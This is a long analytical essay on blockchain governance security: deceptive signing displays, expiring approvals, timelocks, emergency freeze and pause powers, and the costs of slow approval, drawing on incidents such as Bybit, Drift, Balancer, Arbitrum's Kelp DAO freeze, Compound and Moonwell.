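At WazirX, Radiant and Bybit, the signers kept possession of their keys and followed the normal procedure, but the transaction description they checked before signing was false. WazirX blamed the display provided by its custody company, Liminal, while Liminal denied that anyone had breached its systems. At Bybit, attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and then altered Safe's web page.

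The signers at all three approved a change of control, believing it was a single routine action. That change let the attacker act later without asking them again. The same was probably true at Drift. If so, attackers disguised a permission change as an ordinary transaction in four of the seven thefts.

A second check is of little use if it depends on the same machine as the first. Radiant's developers had simulated their transactions to see the effects before signing, and the simulation looked normal too. An independent display needs its own device and software, and it has to work out the effect from the exact data the signer is about to approve, because a description supplied by the first screen may be false.

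Drift plans to require its signers to use devices reserved for signing, and someone to verify each transaction outside the main signing interface. OtterSec mentions a tool that lets Safe signers recompute a transaction's hash and compare it with the one they are about to sign. A match confirms that the signer and the tool are dealing with the same transaction, but not that the transaction is wise.

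The display must therefore also state the effect in words. A line such as "this gives control of all deposits to an address that has never been used" is much harder to approve by mistake than a string of digits. c4lvin recommends a readable display like this, along with hardware that isolates the keys. The hardware prevents a thief from copying a key, but its owner can still use it to sign a request they have misunderstood.

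Choudhury also recommends a second interface, and works for Range, a company that sells one. That is a commercial interest, but the thefts at WazirX, Radiant and Bybit support the advice, because a signer who could see the transaction's real effect would have had good reason to refuse.

### Approvals that expire

OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) warned about approvals that never expire more than a year before the Drift theft. OtterSec, a security firm that Drift has since hired, wrote it after the Bybit theft. It examines how a team can sign safely if its members cannot trust what they see. OtterSec found this very hard with durable nonces, because an attacker can collect signatures and use them at any later time.

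In OtterSec's procedure for ordinary transactions, each signer first confirms on the public ledger that no durable nonce is linked to their key. One person signs and submits the transaction, then everyone waits two minutes and checks the ledger for anything unexpected. If nothing has appeared, any other signature the attacker captured from that person has expired, and the next person can sign. This prevents the attacker from building up a hidden stock of approvals. For a group that needs five signatures, the waiting adds about ten minutes, which is little compared with a two-day timelock. The procedure depends on an accurate view of the ledger, so the signers should not check it on a computer that may be infected.

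When Drift's council changed on 27 March, the signatures that the thieves already had became useless, as if they had expired. By 30 March the thieves had enough new ones. This suggests that expiry would have forced them to repeat the deception, with another chance of exposure each time, but would not have stopped them, because they could repeat it within three days.

A very short limit gives more protection. If approvals expire after 90 seconds, a thief has to mislead two people at almost the same time and act immediately. But so short a limit can also rule out precautions such as signing on computers with no network connection, which c4lvin wants signers to do, because moving a transaction to such a computer and back can easily take longer than 90 seconds. A limit of several hours would allow offline signing and give members in different time zones a chance to respond. It would still have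 prevented the thieves at Drift from using signatures that were a day or more old.

Signers should also be able to withdraw an approval before it takes effect. BlockSec notes that a signer cannot revoke a signature on a durable-nonce transaction unless whoever controls the nonce changes it. A signer who realises an hour later that a request was suspicious may be unable to undo the mistake. Drift plans to disable durable nonces for all its signers.

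### A delay on changes to the approving body

Changes to the council itself are the most powerful ones it can approve, because whoever can replace its members, lower its threshold, shorten its delay or appoint a different administrator can then make any other change. MakerDAO and OpenZeppelin protect the delay by requiring any reduction to wait for the existing delay. The same rule can cover changes to membership, the threshold and the administrator's rights.

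A mandatory delay at Drift would have forced the thieves to wait, in public view, between gaining control and using it. c4lvin proposes a delay of at least 48 hours for changes of this importance. Asymmetric Research, which is advising Drift on its security, has published recommended controls that include delays in proportion to a change's impact.

It is less certain that anyone would have used those 48 hours. The accounts for the durable nonces were visible on the ledger from 23 March, but nobody stopped the attack in the next nine days. Outsiders raised the alarm within about an hour of the theft, but hundreds of millions of dollars leaving is much easier to notice than an entry in a queue. Drift plans to pair its new timelocks with real-time alerts, and this evidence suggests that the alerts matter as much as the length of the delay.

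A delay that applies only to permission changes also helps against deception. The signers at Bybit thought they were making a transfer. If their software had executed transfers immediately but held changes of control for two days, the supposed transfer would not have gone through and would have appeared in the queue as a change of control. The signers would then have learned what they had signed while they could still cancel it. This works only if the software classifies the request by its actual effect, regardless of what the signers' screens show.

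Delaying every change to the council would also delay the removal of a member whose key a thief has stolen, which is a reason to treat suspension and replacement differently. Suppose a council that needs nine signatures from 12 members suspends two of them immediately but keeps the threshold at nine. The suspension does not help a thief, because a change still needs nine signatures, now from only ten people. Appointing replacements can wait out the full delay. However, the council cannot suspend more than three members this way, or too few will remain to approve anything, including the replacements.

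## Emergency powers that bypass the delay

Guardians and security councils can act without waiting for a timelock. Their speed matters because a thief can empty a protocol in minutes, and because attackers can learn of a flaw from a repair published two days before it takes effect.

### How quickly different groups act

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examines 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. It excludes ten collapses of entire economic designs and 94 other cases, such as frauds by a project's own founders, in which no emergency measure could have helped. Somebody could have intervened in the remaining 601 incidents, which caused $9.6 billion in losses. People intervened in 130 of them, which account for $7.5 billion of those losses, so intervention seems to happen mainly in the largest thefts.

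Elem and Talmon verified the timing and outcome of 52 interventions and classified them by scope and authority. Scope is what an intervention affects: a whole network, one asset, one protocol, one module (a single feature of a protocol) or individual accounts. Authority is who can order it: a signer set (a fixed group of keyholders), a delegated body (a council with a limited mandate) or a governance process (a vote or a similarly broad decision).

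| Who acted | Cases | Time to contain the incident | Average containment | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Governance process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The clock starts at the first credible alert, so it excludes the time before anyone noticed the theft, which was six days at Ronin.

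To compare designs, Elem and Talmon add up the expected costs of each:

C + Σ p × (T × D + B)

C is the burden that giving somebody the power places on users, who have to trust that person even if no incident occurs. The sum runs over the types of incident. For each type, p is its probability, T the time to contain it, D the damage per hour and B the one-off disruption that the measure causes to everyone else.

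Suppose there is a 10% chance of a theft this year, the thief would take $20 million an hour, and stopping the protocol would cost its users $1 million. Signers need 30 minutes to stop it, and a council needs 75. The standing cost is $3 million for signers and $1 million for a council. The total expected cost is then $4.1 million with signers and $3.6 million with a council. Signers are cheaper if the chance of a theft exceeds about 13%.

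These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Elem and Talmon estimate C from a protocol's market value, a discount for distrust and the tone of public comments, which software scores from −1 to +1. The average over 271 posts was +0.028, or roughly neutral. They take this to support the idea that public approval lowers the standing cost, but the scores measure only tone and don't show that anyone valued a protocol differently. They also concede that C and B are more useful as aids to thinking than as quantities a designer could measure.

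In the formula, losses also grow without limit, but a real theft ends when the money runs out. The Drift theft took at most about 12 minutes, so a group that needed half an hour to act would have saved nothing. The difference between 30 and 90 minutes matters only when a theft lasts longer than 30 minutes.

About 80% of the losses came from fewer than 50 incidents, so the value of an emergency power depends on a few very large thefts. Elem and Talmon say a statistical test with a p-value below 0.001 confirms that losses follow a power law. In the usual form of that test, a value that low is evidence against a power law, but the 80% figure is enough to show that losses are concentrated.

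### Why the votes have the highest score

The 87.8% for votes is the average of five scores. Blockchain reorganisations at Ethereum in 2016 and Gnosis in 2025 and a change to MakerDAO's rules in March 2023 each scored 100%, a recovery on the Sui network scored 73%, and a list of blocked accounts at VeChain scored 66%. Most of these votes recovered money that somebody else had already trapped. At Gnosis, a freeze stopped the stolen assets from moving about a month before the network recovered $9.4 million of them.

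In May 2025, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Validators trapped $162 million by refusing transactions from two of the thieves' addresses, and a vote later approved the recovery. That was about 73% of the total, the same figure the study credits to the vote. If the validators had waited for the vote, the thieves could have moved all the money.

MakerDAO's vote responded to a fall in the price of USDC, not a theft. Elem and Talmon caution that the five cases are few and mixed, and that votes suit recovery better than containment. The gap between signers and delegated bodies is also weak evidence, since one case can change an average of nine cases by up to 11 percentage points, and the two groups may have faced different kinds of attack.

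In the study, narrow measures, which targeted accounts or modules, contained 43.5% on average, while broad measures, which stopped a protocol or network, contained 40.4%. The median time was 90 minutes for narrow measures and 114 for broad ones. These differences are too small to show that narrow measures work better, but nothing in them suggests that sparing uninvolved users makes containment worse.

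A narrow emergency measure can still fail to stop a theft. In November 2025 the operators of Sonic, another network, froze a thief's account within two hours, but the thief still took 78.5% of the money. The freeze blocked transfers sent from the account, but the thief had used signed approvals that let a different address collect the funds.

### Balancer's expired pauses

That theft was part of an attack on Balancer, an exchange whose users deposit tokens in shared pools for others to trade against. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in some of the pools. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the total stolen at more than $100 million across nine networks.

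Balancer's developers had given each of these pools a pause power that expired after a fixed time, so that users would eventually not have to trust whoever held it. The power had already expired in the version 5 pools, so nobody could pause them, but it was still active in the newer version 6 pools. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that Hypernative's automatic controls responded within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that a minute later every version 6 pool that Balancer could pause had stopped. ForkLog reports that the version 5 pools took most of the damage, while the version 6 pools escaped extensive losses.

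This comes closer to an experiment than most cases do, because the same attackers used the same flaw on the same day against pools run by the same team. But the comparison is imperfect because the attackers may have started with the older pools, or those pools may have held more money. The overall savings don't isolate the effect of the pause either, since AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* includes money that friendly hackers recovered as well as money that emergency measures protected.

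Defenders had no narrow power to use, so they turned to broader ones. About two hours into the attack, according to Rekt, the validators of Berachain, one of the nine networks, stopped the whole network, including services that had nothing to do with Balancer.

Elem and Talmon recommend that a power to pause expire only after a security milestone, such as a mathematical proof that the code is correct or a long period without a serious flaw. The second kind of milestone might not have protected Balancer, because the affected pools had been running for years. FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after 120 million Balancer hack* (2025) notes that Balancer had also undergone several audits. An organisation could instead keep the power to pause but limit how long each pause lasts, so users need not fear a permanent one.

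### Why a captured pause does less damage than a captured grant

An expiry date on a forgotten grant would have prevented the theft at Ronin. At Balancer, the power to pause the pools had expired, which left them defenceless. The cases differ because a thief who captures a power to grant can take everything the system holds, while one who captures a power to pause can interrupt the service but cannot take the deposits.

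Suppose a protocol holds $500 million and each day of interruption costs its users $1 million. A thief who gains the power to pause the protocol for 12 hours can do about $500,000 of damage, and one who can pause it for seven days can do about $7 million. A thief who can install new software can take the full $500 million. The thief also gains little from a pause, except perhaps through a ransom or a bet that the protocol's token will fall.

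| Emergency power | Who can use it | Worst use by a captor | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a waiting change (ENS) | 5 of 8 members | Block every change | July 2028, unless voters extend it |
| Short freeze (ZKsync) | 1 to 9 of 12 members, as the council decides | Stop the protocol | Within 12 hours |
| Long freeze (ZKsync) | 9 of 12 members | Stop the protocol | Within 7 days |
| Emergency upgrade (ZKsync) | 9 of 12 council members, 5 of 8 guardians and a foundation | Take the deposits | No automatic end |
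| Emergency upgrade (Arbitrum) | 9 of 12 members | Take the deposits | No automatic end |

ZKsync's rules follow the asymmetry by requiring more people to agree to stronger measures. But a time limit protects users only if nobody can keep renewing the freeze. OpenZeppelin (2024) reviewed the code and found that a captured council could stop the protocol indefinitely by starting one freeze after another. It proposed that once a freeze ends, the council must wait for a software upgrade before using the same freeze again, and the developers fixed the flaw. Under such a limit, however, a council that wastes its freezes on false alarms cannot stop a real attack until an upgrade goes through.

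Even a single pause can do serious harm. When BNB Chain's validators halted the network during a theft in October 2022, they also stopped everyone else's transactions. If a pause prevents borrowers from repaying their loans while prices fall, the borrowers may lose their collateral when the pause ends. Compound avoids this by not letting its guardian pause repayments or withdrawals.

Elem and Talmon's formula understates the harm of long pauses. They treat disruption as a one-time shock, reasoning that a three-hour pause is not three times as bad as a one-hour pause. That may be true of pauses lasting a few hours, but a user who needs money for a payment tomorrow is much worse off after a seven-day freeze than after a 12-hour one.

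A power to cancel proposals doesn't end on its own, and anyone who gains control of it can block repairs as well as thefts. At ENS, a captured council could even cancel the proposal to remove its power. The power's expiry date is therefore an essential safeguard, because it is the only limit that doesn't depend on a proposal the council could cancel.

A group with emergency powers can also do harm if it stops acting. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed a "walkaway test", under which a Stage 1 rollup would have to keep users' withdrawals safe and available even if its security council never acted again. On the rollup Scroll, a small multisig could pause the network indefinitely, and a minority of council members could lift the pause. If all of them disappeared during a pause, users' money would stay trapped. A pause that expires automatically, like the one Base and related rollups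 use, prevents this.

One reply objected that the test belongs at Stage 2. Users at Stage 1 already rely on an honest council, so a rule that assumes no council would leave little difference between the stages. This dispute is more about labels than safety, because a rollup that fails the test needs its council for ordinary operation as well as for emergencies, whatever its stage.

### Arbitrum's council and the stolen ether

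On 18 April 2026, thieves stole about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a protocol whose token represents deposited ether. Two days later, Arbitrum's security council froze 30,766 ether linked to the theft, worth about $71 million. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to 11:26 pm Eastern time on 21 April, but it must have happened on the 20th, because The Block published *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) early on the 21st.

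The council had no separate power to freeze an account. It used its general power to replace software, in three steps within one transaction:

1. It upgraded a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum, adding a function that could impersonate any sender.
2. It sent a message in the thief's name, moving the ether to an address that only a vote of the DAO can unlock.
3. It restored the original contract.

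The restriction was narrow, but the same nine signatures would have been enough to move anyone's money. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* adds that law enforcement had supplied information about the thief's identity.

Supporters replying to the council's announcement argued that the thief would have moved the ether long before a vote could finish, and they praised the council for letting voters decide on releasing the money. Robby Greenfield agreed that the freeze was right but objected that nothing limits the power to recovering stolen funds. Other commenters asked who may request such an action and which conditions justify it. The supporters may be right about the result, but the critics have the stronger argument about the rules, because good judgement in one clear case does not restrain a future council when the case is less clear.

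Returning the money took much longer than freezing it. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that the DAO backed its release to a recovery fund with 90.96% support. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70M ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* estimated that the remaining votes and waiting periods would take about 35 days. A longer delay suits payments because a wrongful payment, unlike a wrongful freeze, usually cannot be undone.

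By then, the freeze had put the ether within reach of a court, and other people had claimed it. The Defiant's *Lawyer Attempts to Seize Frozen ETH Linked to Kelp Exploit* describes a restraining notice on behalf of people who had won damages against North Korea in US courts. Investigators blamed North Korea for the theft.

The council used the same method again on 30 October 2026, the day after a theft from the exchange Binance. It moved 8,425 ether and 74.6 million Arbitrum tokens out of the thief's control, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026). A vote on returning the funds to Binance reached quorum on 2 December. If approved, the return would be delayed by at least 18 days, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

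A narrower power to freeze accounts would not by itself replace the Arbitrum Security Council's power to install software. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes an urgent repair completed about two hours after the council learned of the need. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) for 24 May describes another repair, which took about 66 hours and fixed a flaw in the timelock itself. A pause would not have corrected either fault, and a public two-day delay would have revealed both before they were fixed.

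### Misuse and drift

Sui's validators froze the stolen $162 million without a vote. Holders of 90.9% of the staked tokens later voted for the recovery, while the Sui Foundation abstained to remain neutral. The freeze can be defended on the grounds that it saved most of the victims' money and that a public vote decided what happened next. The objection is that validators could use the same power to block anyone's transactions, including those of a government's critics.

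Emergency powers to freeze funds are fairly common on blockchains. Elem and Talmon cite a Bybit survey of 166 networks, which found that 16 already had such powers and 19 more could add them with small changes. VeChain objected to its place in the survey because its community had voted for the list of blocked accounts in 2019. The vote gives the power more legitimacy, but a blocked user still can't spend the money, just as if a single keyholder had frozen it.

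**Scroll's lower quorum.** A group can also use emergency powers to change its voting rules. In November 2025, Scroll had too few active voters to be sure of passing a software upgrade in December, because inactive representatives held more than half of the delegated votes. Scroll Foundation's *Emergency Quorum Adjustment* proposed that the security council cut the quorum from 2.1 million tokens to about 1.6 million without a vote. A wallet that automatically abstained would supply about 500,000 of those, and other voters would supply the remaining 1.1 million.

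One critic valued 1.6 million tokens at only about $160,000 and said the shortage was hardly an emergency because it had been obvious for months. The foundation replied that only it could submit proposals and that a vote could not release funds automatically. These limits reduced the danger of a purchased vote, but only because the foundation, not the voters, controlled the process.

A majority of the council approved the quorum cut. By then, the foundation reported, enough new votes had arrived that the old quorum would no longer be a problem if the new representatives stayed active. The foundation described the cut as temporary, meant for one voting cycle. Commenters had asked for a review date or a turnout level that would restore the old quorum, but the foundation's announcement gave neither. *Scroll Moves to Cut Security Council and Trim DAO as Struggles Mount* reports that Scroll later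 proposed dissolving the council and handing its powers to a new administrative multisig.

Governments have the same difficulty. Elem and Talmon point to Israel, which has repeatedly renewed a state of emergency since 1948. Some of its laws remain valid only while the emergency lasts, so Israel would have to replace them before ending it.

**Renewal at ENS.** An expiry date guards against this kind of drift, but whoever controls the renewal vote can then remove the check. In June 2026 the company ENS Labs proposed moving the DAO's treasury to a foundation. Its founder, Nick Johnson, delegated about 3.26 million tokens to himself, roughly half of the delegated votes. Brantly Millegan, a member of the security council, called the plan treasury capture and said he would prepare a veto, according to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council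 Renewal*.

The council's power was due to expire on 24 July. A proposal to renew it for two years failed, with 1.14 million votes for and 3.86 million against (Tally, 2026). Without Johnson's votes, the proposal would have passed by almost two to one. Johnson said he supported a council but not the current members.

ENS (2026) describes the replacement council, which took office days before the old council's power lapsed. Cancelling a proposal now takes five of eight signatures, up from four under the old council. The new council includes Johnson but not Millegan. Its charter allows vetoes under listed conditions, such as when votes were obtained through fraud or a flash loan, but not merely because a decision is unpopular.

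In the *Discussion* of the new council, one delegate accepted the need for a clearer mandate but opposed weakening the council during a dispute over the treasury. The Block's *ENS Foundation takes administrative control of $65 million Endowment following tokenholder vote* (2026) reports that the foundation had control of the endowment by August. Payments from the endowment must wait nine days, and the new council can cancel them.

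### The limits in use

An emergency group's powers can be kept narrow, and software can enforce some of the limits. The emergency committee of the exchange Curve can stop the release of new tokens but cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals, even if all its members agree. Software cannot determine whether a vote involved fraud, however, so the conditions in the ENS charter depend on the honesty of the ENS group's members, their signed agreements and a procedure for removing anyone who breaks them.

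Requiring few signatures is also safer when the emergency power is narrow. Liqwid, a lending protocol, lets its core team stop transaction processing with one signature if price data fails, and the stop takes 5 to 15 minutes. A thief who stole that key could disrupt the protocol but could not use the key to lend out or withdraw deposits. A separate guardian, which needs four signatures, can pause the markets.

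**Automatic expiry.** A group can give up an emergency power before it expires. StakeWise's emergency multisig recovered $20.7 million stolen in the Balancer attack by destroying the thief's tokens and issuing replacements. The team then started a vote to renounce that power, which removed a target for future thieves but also meant that StakeWise could not repeat the rescue. The vote to renew a power that can only restrict permissions should take place well before the power expires, so that nobody can use the threat of a lapse in the power to force a change in the group's members.

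**Later review.** Arbitrum's council must publish reports, which let voters replace members who acted badly and give members who care about their reputations a reason to be careful. The reports don't deter a thief who has stolen the members' keys. Elem and Talmon advised Gnosis to publish its criteria for intervening, including how much money must be at risk, before the next incident. Reviewers can then compare a council's decision with a standard set before anyone knew who would benefit.

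## What it costs to slow legitimate changes

Emergency powers cover only the actions their designers foresaw. Any other repair has to wait for the ordinary vote and timelock while the fault keeps doing damage. Slow procedures also delay useful work and give people a reason to look for ways around them.

### Repairs that come late

On 29 September 2021, after a vote of 729,781 to 0, Compound changed how it rewards users with COMP tokens. The update contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021), the pause guardian could not pause rewards, so any fix had to go through the usual process, which took at least seven days.

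At first the possible loss seemed limited to the 280,000 COMP in the contract that paid the rewards. But a reserve contract had built up about two months of further rewards, which would move to the first contract as soon as anyone called one of the reserve's functions. CoinGape's *COMP tanks 8% after facing second exploit in less than a week* quotes Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, as saying that developers had hoped a fix would take effect before that happened. Somebody called the function within days, which put another 202,472 COMP at risk.

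The repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update. Compound (2021) reports that users had returned 163,000 COMP, left 130,000 unclaimed and kept about 200,000, which were worth about $60 million at the time. An immediate fix would have protected the second batch, but the totals don't show how many of the tokens users kept came from it.

The wait also exposed a fault in the first proposed repair. Within hours of the discovery, a developer proposed temporarily switching off all rewards. The proposal won by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but it would have caused transactions to fail on some other services that automatically collected COMP for their users. According to Tally, some voters opposed the proposal because they thought uninterrupted service mattered more than the remaining tokens. The developer cancelled the proposal after the vote, and Compound adopted a repair that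 kept those services running.

In August 2022 another update to Compound froze its $800 million ether market, although The Defiant's *Compound ETH Market Frozen Due to Upgrade Bug* reports that the update had passed three audits. The fix again needed about a week. In the meantime users could not borrow or withdraw collateral, as The Block's *Protocol upgrade accidentally freezes ETH on Compound for 7 days* explains, though they could still repay debts. Nobody stole anything, but the exit window was useless to these users because the fault prevented them from withdrawing.

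The 2022 fix restored the earlier price feeds. After the 2021 bug, a Compound contributor had suggested a way for the community to reverse a flawed proposal. For example, voters could approve each change together with its reversal, which a guardian could then trigger without delay at any time in the next two weeks. This power is fairly safe because it can only restore a recent state of the system. But a guardian could still abuse it to reopen a security hole that the change had closed.

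### A price error at Moonwell

Moonwell, another lending protocol, changed some of its price feeds on 15 February 2026, including the one for cbETH, a token that represents ether plus the rewards it has earned. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or $2,200. The new feed left out the step that converts ether to dollars, so Moonwell valued the token at $1.12. This made loans secured by cbETH look unsafe. Automated traders then took the cbETH by repaying about a dollar of debt per token, as the protocol's rules allowed.

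Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that Anthias Labs, the protocol's risk manager, noticed the false price of cbETH within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit for cbETH almost to zero. This stopped people from borrowing cbETH too cheaply, but traders could still seize the collateral behind existing loans. A power to pause liquidations could have stopped them. Correcting the price feed required a vote and a timelock. Cryptonewz (2026) gives five days for the timelock alone, but Rekt gives five days for both steps. If Rekt is right, the timelock took two days, assuming the vote took Moonwell's usual three.

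Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in loans that nobody would repay, and 181 borrowers had a net loss of about $2.68 million, according to a recovery plan summarised by MEXC (2026). It isn't clear how much of this the delay caused. Rekt gives the same figure, 1,096 cbETH, for the seizures in the first four minutes and for the whole incident, which would mean that the following days cost very little. But Rekt also writes that liquidations continued, and the recovery plan covers losses up to 18 February.

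The faulty change had already passed review by people and by GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool, and won 99.1% of the votes. It had then gone through the same waiting period that later delayed the correction. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, had helped write the code. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* (2026), the auditor who first blamed the model later accepted that senior developers could have made the same mistake, but still criticised the project's testing. An automatic test comparing the new price with the old one would have found the error in seconds.

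A much shorter delay on new prices might also have helped. Sky's *Security Mechanisms* describes a one-hour delay on each new price for collateral such as ether, during which the company that supplies the prices can freeze the current one. If Moonwell had held back new prices for an hour, and Anthias Labs had spotted the false one as quickly as it did, any loss of collateral could have been avoided. In a real crash, however, the protocol would be lending against hour-old prices.

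### Contracts that nobody can change

The contracts that hold deposits at Tornado Cash, the payment-mixing service, have no administrator and no upgrade procedure, so users who wait for a repair will never get one.

On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, an elliptic curve that Tornado Cash's withdrawal proofs depend on, was no longer secure. Users submit these proofs to show that they made a deposit without revealing which one, so anyone who can forge a proof can take other people's money. White reports that Tornado Cash held about $491 million, and that Justin Drake, a researcher at the foundation, saw a "material chance" that one forged proof could drain it. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, adds that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

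The foundation could only advise users to withdraw over the coming weeks. Every depositor has to hear the warning and act on it, and those who have forgotten their deposits or lost interest will probably leave them there. If the contract had been upgradeable, a few developers could have protected everyone at once.

But nobody can rewrite these contracts, so the attacker who captured Tornado Cash's token vote in 2023 couldn't either. People who make a contract permanent assume that an attacker capturing the upgrade power is a greater danger than an undiscovered flaw, and that assumption becomes less safe as attackers get better at finding flaws.

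### What approval boards achieve in ordinary software

Companies that run ordinary software have long dealt with slow approval. Many send changes to a change advisory board, a committee of managers and specialists who did not write the change. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has surveyed people in the industry to compare companies with and without such outside approval.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that outside approval slowed delivery and that surveys gave no evidence that it made changes less likely to fail. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, as quoted by Kosli, reports the same pattern and says that companies with outside approval took longer to restore service after a failure. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a finding that organisations with formal outside approval were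 2.6 times as likely to be poor performers.

These are correlations, so they can't show that the boards were useless. Suppose a board halves the failure rate, but companies set up boards only for systems whose changes are twice as likely to fail. Changes would then fail equally often with and without boards, and a survey would show no benefit. The respondents also describe their own employers, and those who dislike a slow process may judge its results harshly.

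A 2021 review by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), used firms' own records of more than a million changes to live systems in 2019. Pinsent Masons' *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that 1.6% of changes caused an incident, and that about 80 incidents per firm affected customers, which implies a sample of about 24 firms. The incident rate was 3.8% for major changes and 1.5% for emergency changes.

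HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that boards approved over 90% of the major changes the FCA reviewed, and that some had never rejected one. The FCA questioned whether such boards were effective, but a high approval rate alone is weak evidence against them. If about 4% of major changes are faulty, a perfect board would approve about 96%. A board may also lead people to fix bad proposals before submitting them. The published findings don't show whether the changes that boards rejected were worse than the ones they approved, which would be more useful to know.

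The fast route for emergency changes did not lead to more accidents at these firms. This result is more surprising, because emergency changes often skip the usual checks. The FCA thought firms might be more alert to risk in an emergency. Emergency repairs may also be smaller than other changes.

There is still a case for some control. The FCA found that firms whose rules for managing changes had been in place for at least a year had more successful changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, which draws on a separate survey, found that effective change management was associated with more reliable service, but sending every change to a board was not. DORA still recommends that a second person approve each change, preferably a colleague who understands the work, with automated tests to support the review.

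The surveys and the FCA's records mostly concern accidents, whereas a timelock also protects against theft. A board that never catches a programming error might still stop a dishonest employee. The software evidence is therefore a better guide to the drawbacks of slow approval than to its security benefits.

### Small changes at once, large changes later

The usual remedy is to let small changes take effect immediately and delay the rest. Suppose a company makes 500 permission changes a year, and 450 of them could each do at most $10,000 of damage. As in the earlier model, one change in 1,000 is bad and each hour of waiting costs $50. A two-day delay then costs $2,400 per change but prevents an expected loss of at most $10 on each small one. Delaying all 450 small changes would cost $1.08 million a year to prevent at most $4,500 of expected losses.

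Sky calls its version instant access modules. Its voters set the limits in advance, and changes within those limits skip the governance delay. One module lets anyone adjust how much of Sky's dollar token borrowers can create against a given type of collateral, up to a maximum that voters have chosen. Another, SP-BEAM, controls interest rates. Block Analitica's *Sky SP-BEAM overview* lists its limits:

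- a lowest and a highest permitted rate
- a maximum size for each change
- a minimum time between changes.

Voters can also switch SP-BEAM off without waiting for the delay.

Capping the size of each change is not enough on its own, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend $1,000 a day, and its manager can raise that limit without further approval. The table shows the highest daily spending limit the manager could reach under different rules.

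| Rule for immediate increases | After 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% a day | $1,949 | $17,449 | $5.3 million |
| At most $100 a day | $1,700 | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| At most 10% a day, and never more than 50% above the last fully approved limit | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,500 |

The last rule works because the company measures increases from a baseline that only the slow process can raise. If each immediate increase reset the baseline, the rule would allow as much growth as the first rule. Sky's maximum and minimum rates serve the same purpose.

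The minimum time between changes limits how many changes a thief can make before somebody reacts. A thief who can make one change immediately and another every 16 hours will have made three if somebody shuts the module after 47 hours. The maximum size of a change should therefore be small enough that three in a row are tolerable.

Changes that are each within their limits can still do harm together. The lending protocol Aave caps the price it will accept for wstETH, a token that represents staked ether and grows in value as it earns rewards. The cap stops attackers from inflating the price and borrowing against the token. Software calculates the cap by taking a past exchange rate and adding an allowance for growth since the date of that rate.

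On 10 March 2026 an automated agent made its first update to these two settings. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that the update was meant to raise the stored rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the true rate a week earlier. But Aave let the stored rate rise by no more than 3% every three days, so it reached only 1.1919. The date had no such limit and changed in full. Aave then added a week's growth to a rate that was too low. The resulting cap, 1.1939, was about 2.85% below the market rate, and traders liquidated about $26 million of collateral from 34 accounts.

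Here the safety limit helped cause the error. Chaos Labs, whose software made the update, blamed mismatched limits in Aave's contracts rather than its own design. LlamaRisk (2026), in *Post-Mortem*, replied that the 3% limit was public and fixed, so the software should have allowed for it. LlamaRisk's argument is stronger, because a trial run on a copy of the system would have revealed the problem before the update went live.

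Before anyone gives an agent such powers, LlamaRisk recommends that an independent reviewer work out what would happen if the agent made the most extreme update its limits allow. LlamaRisk has a stake in the outcome, because it also asked to become a co-signer on such updates, but the test is sensible whoever runs it. The reviewer needs to try extreme values of several settings together, because a combination of settings caused the harm at Aave.

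Permissions combine in the same way. Letting the shop's agent read customer records might qualify as a small change, and so might letting it email outside addresses. But an agent with both permissions can send the customer list to a stranger. A fast lane for permissions therefore has to check everything the agent could do after the change.

Fast lanes are also useful for repairs. Aave's staff cut the borrowing limit for wstETH and then corrected the stored rate by hand, without a full vote. Aave ended up with no unpaid loans. Moonwell had no comparable way to correct its feed. But Aave's price error was also far smaller than Moonwell's, so the better result doesn't prove that Aave's rules were better.

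### Ways around a slow rule

People who expect a long wait tend to put more into each request. DORA found that heavy approval processes led to larger, less frequent releases, which were more likely to fail. The FCA found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had fewer incidents. Compound's faulty 2021 update combined a new way of distributing rewards with a fix for an older bug. If each part of an update has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault, a bundle of 20 parts has an 18% chance of at least one, and reviewers have to search all 20 parts to find it.

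Slow approval can lead people to request more access than the task needs. An engineer who must wait two days for access to the orders table may request the whole database, in case the agent needs another table next week. The delay then leaves the agent with wider permissions than it would have had under a faster rule. Grants that expire automatically limit this damage, but they also make the engineer wait for approval more often.

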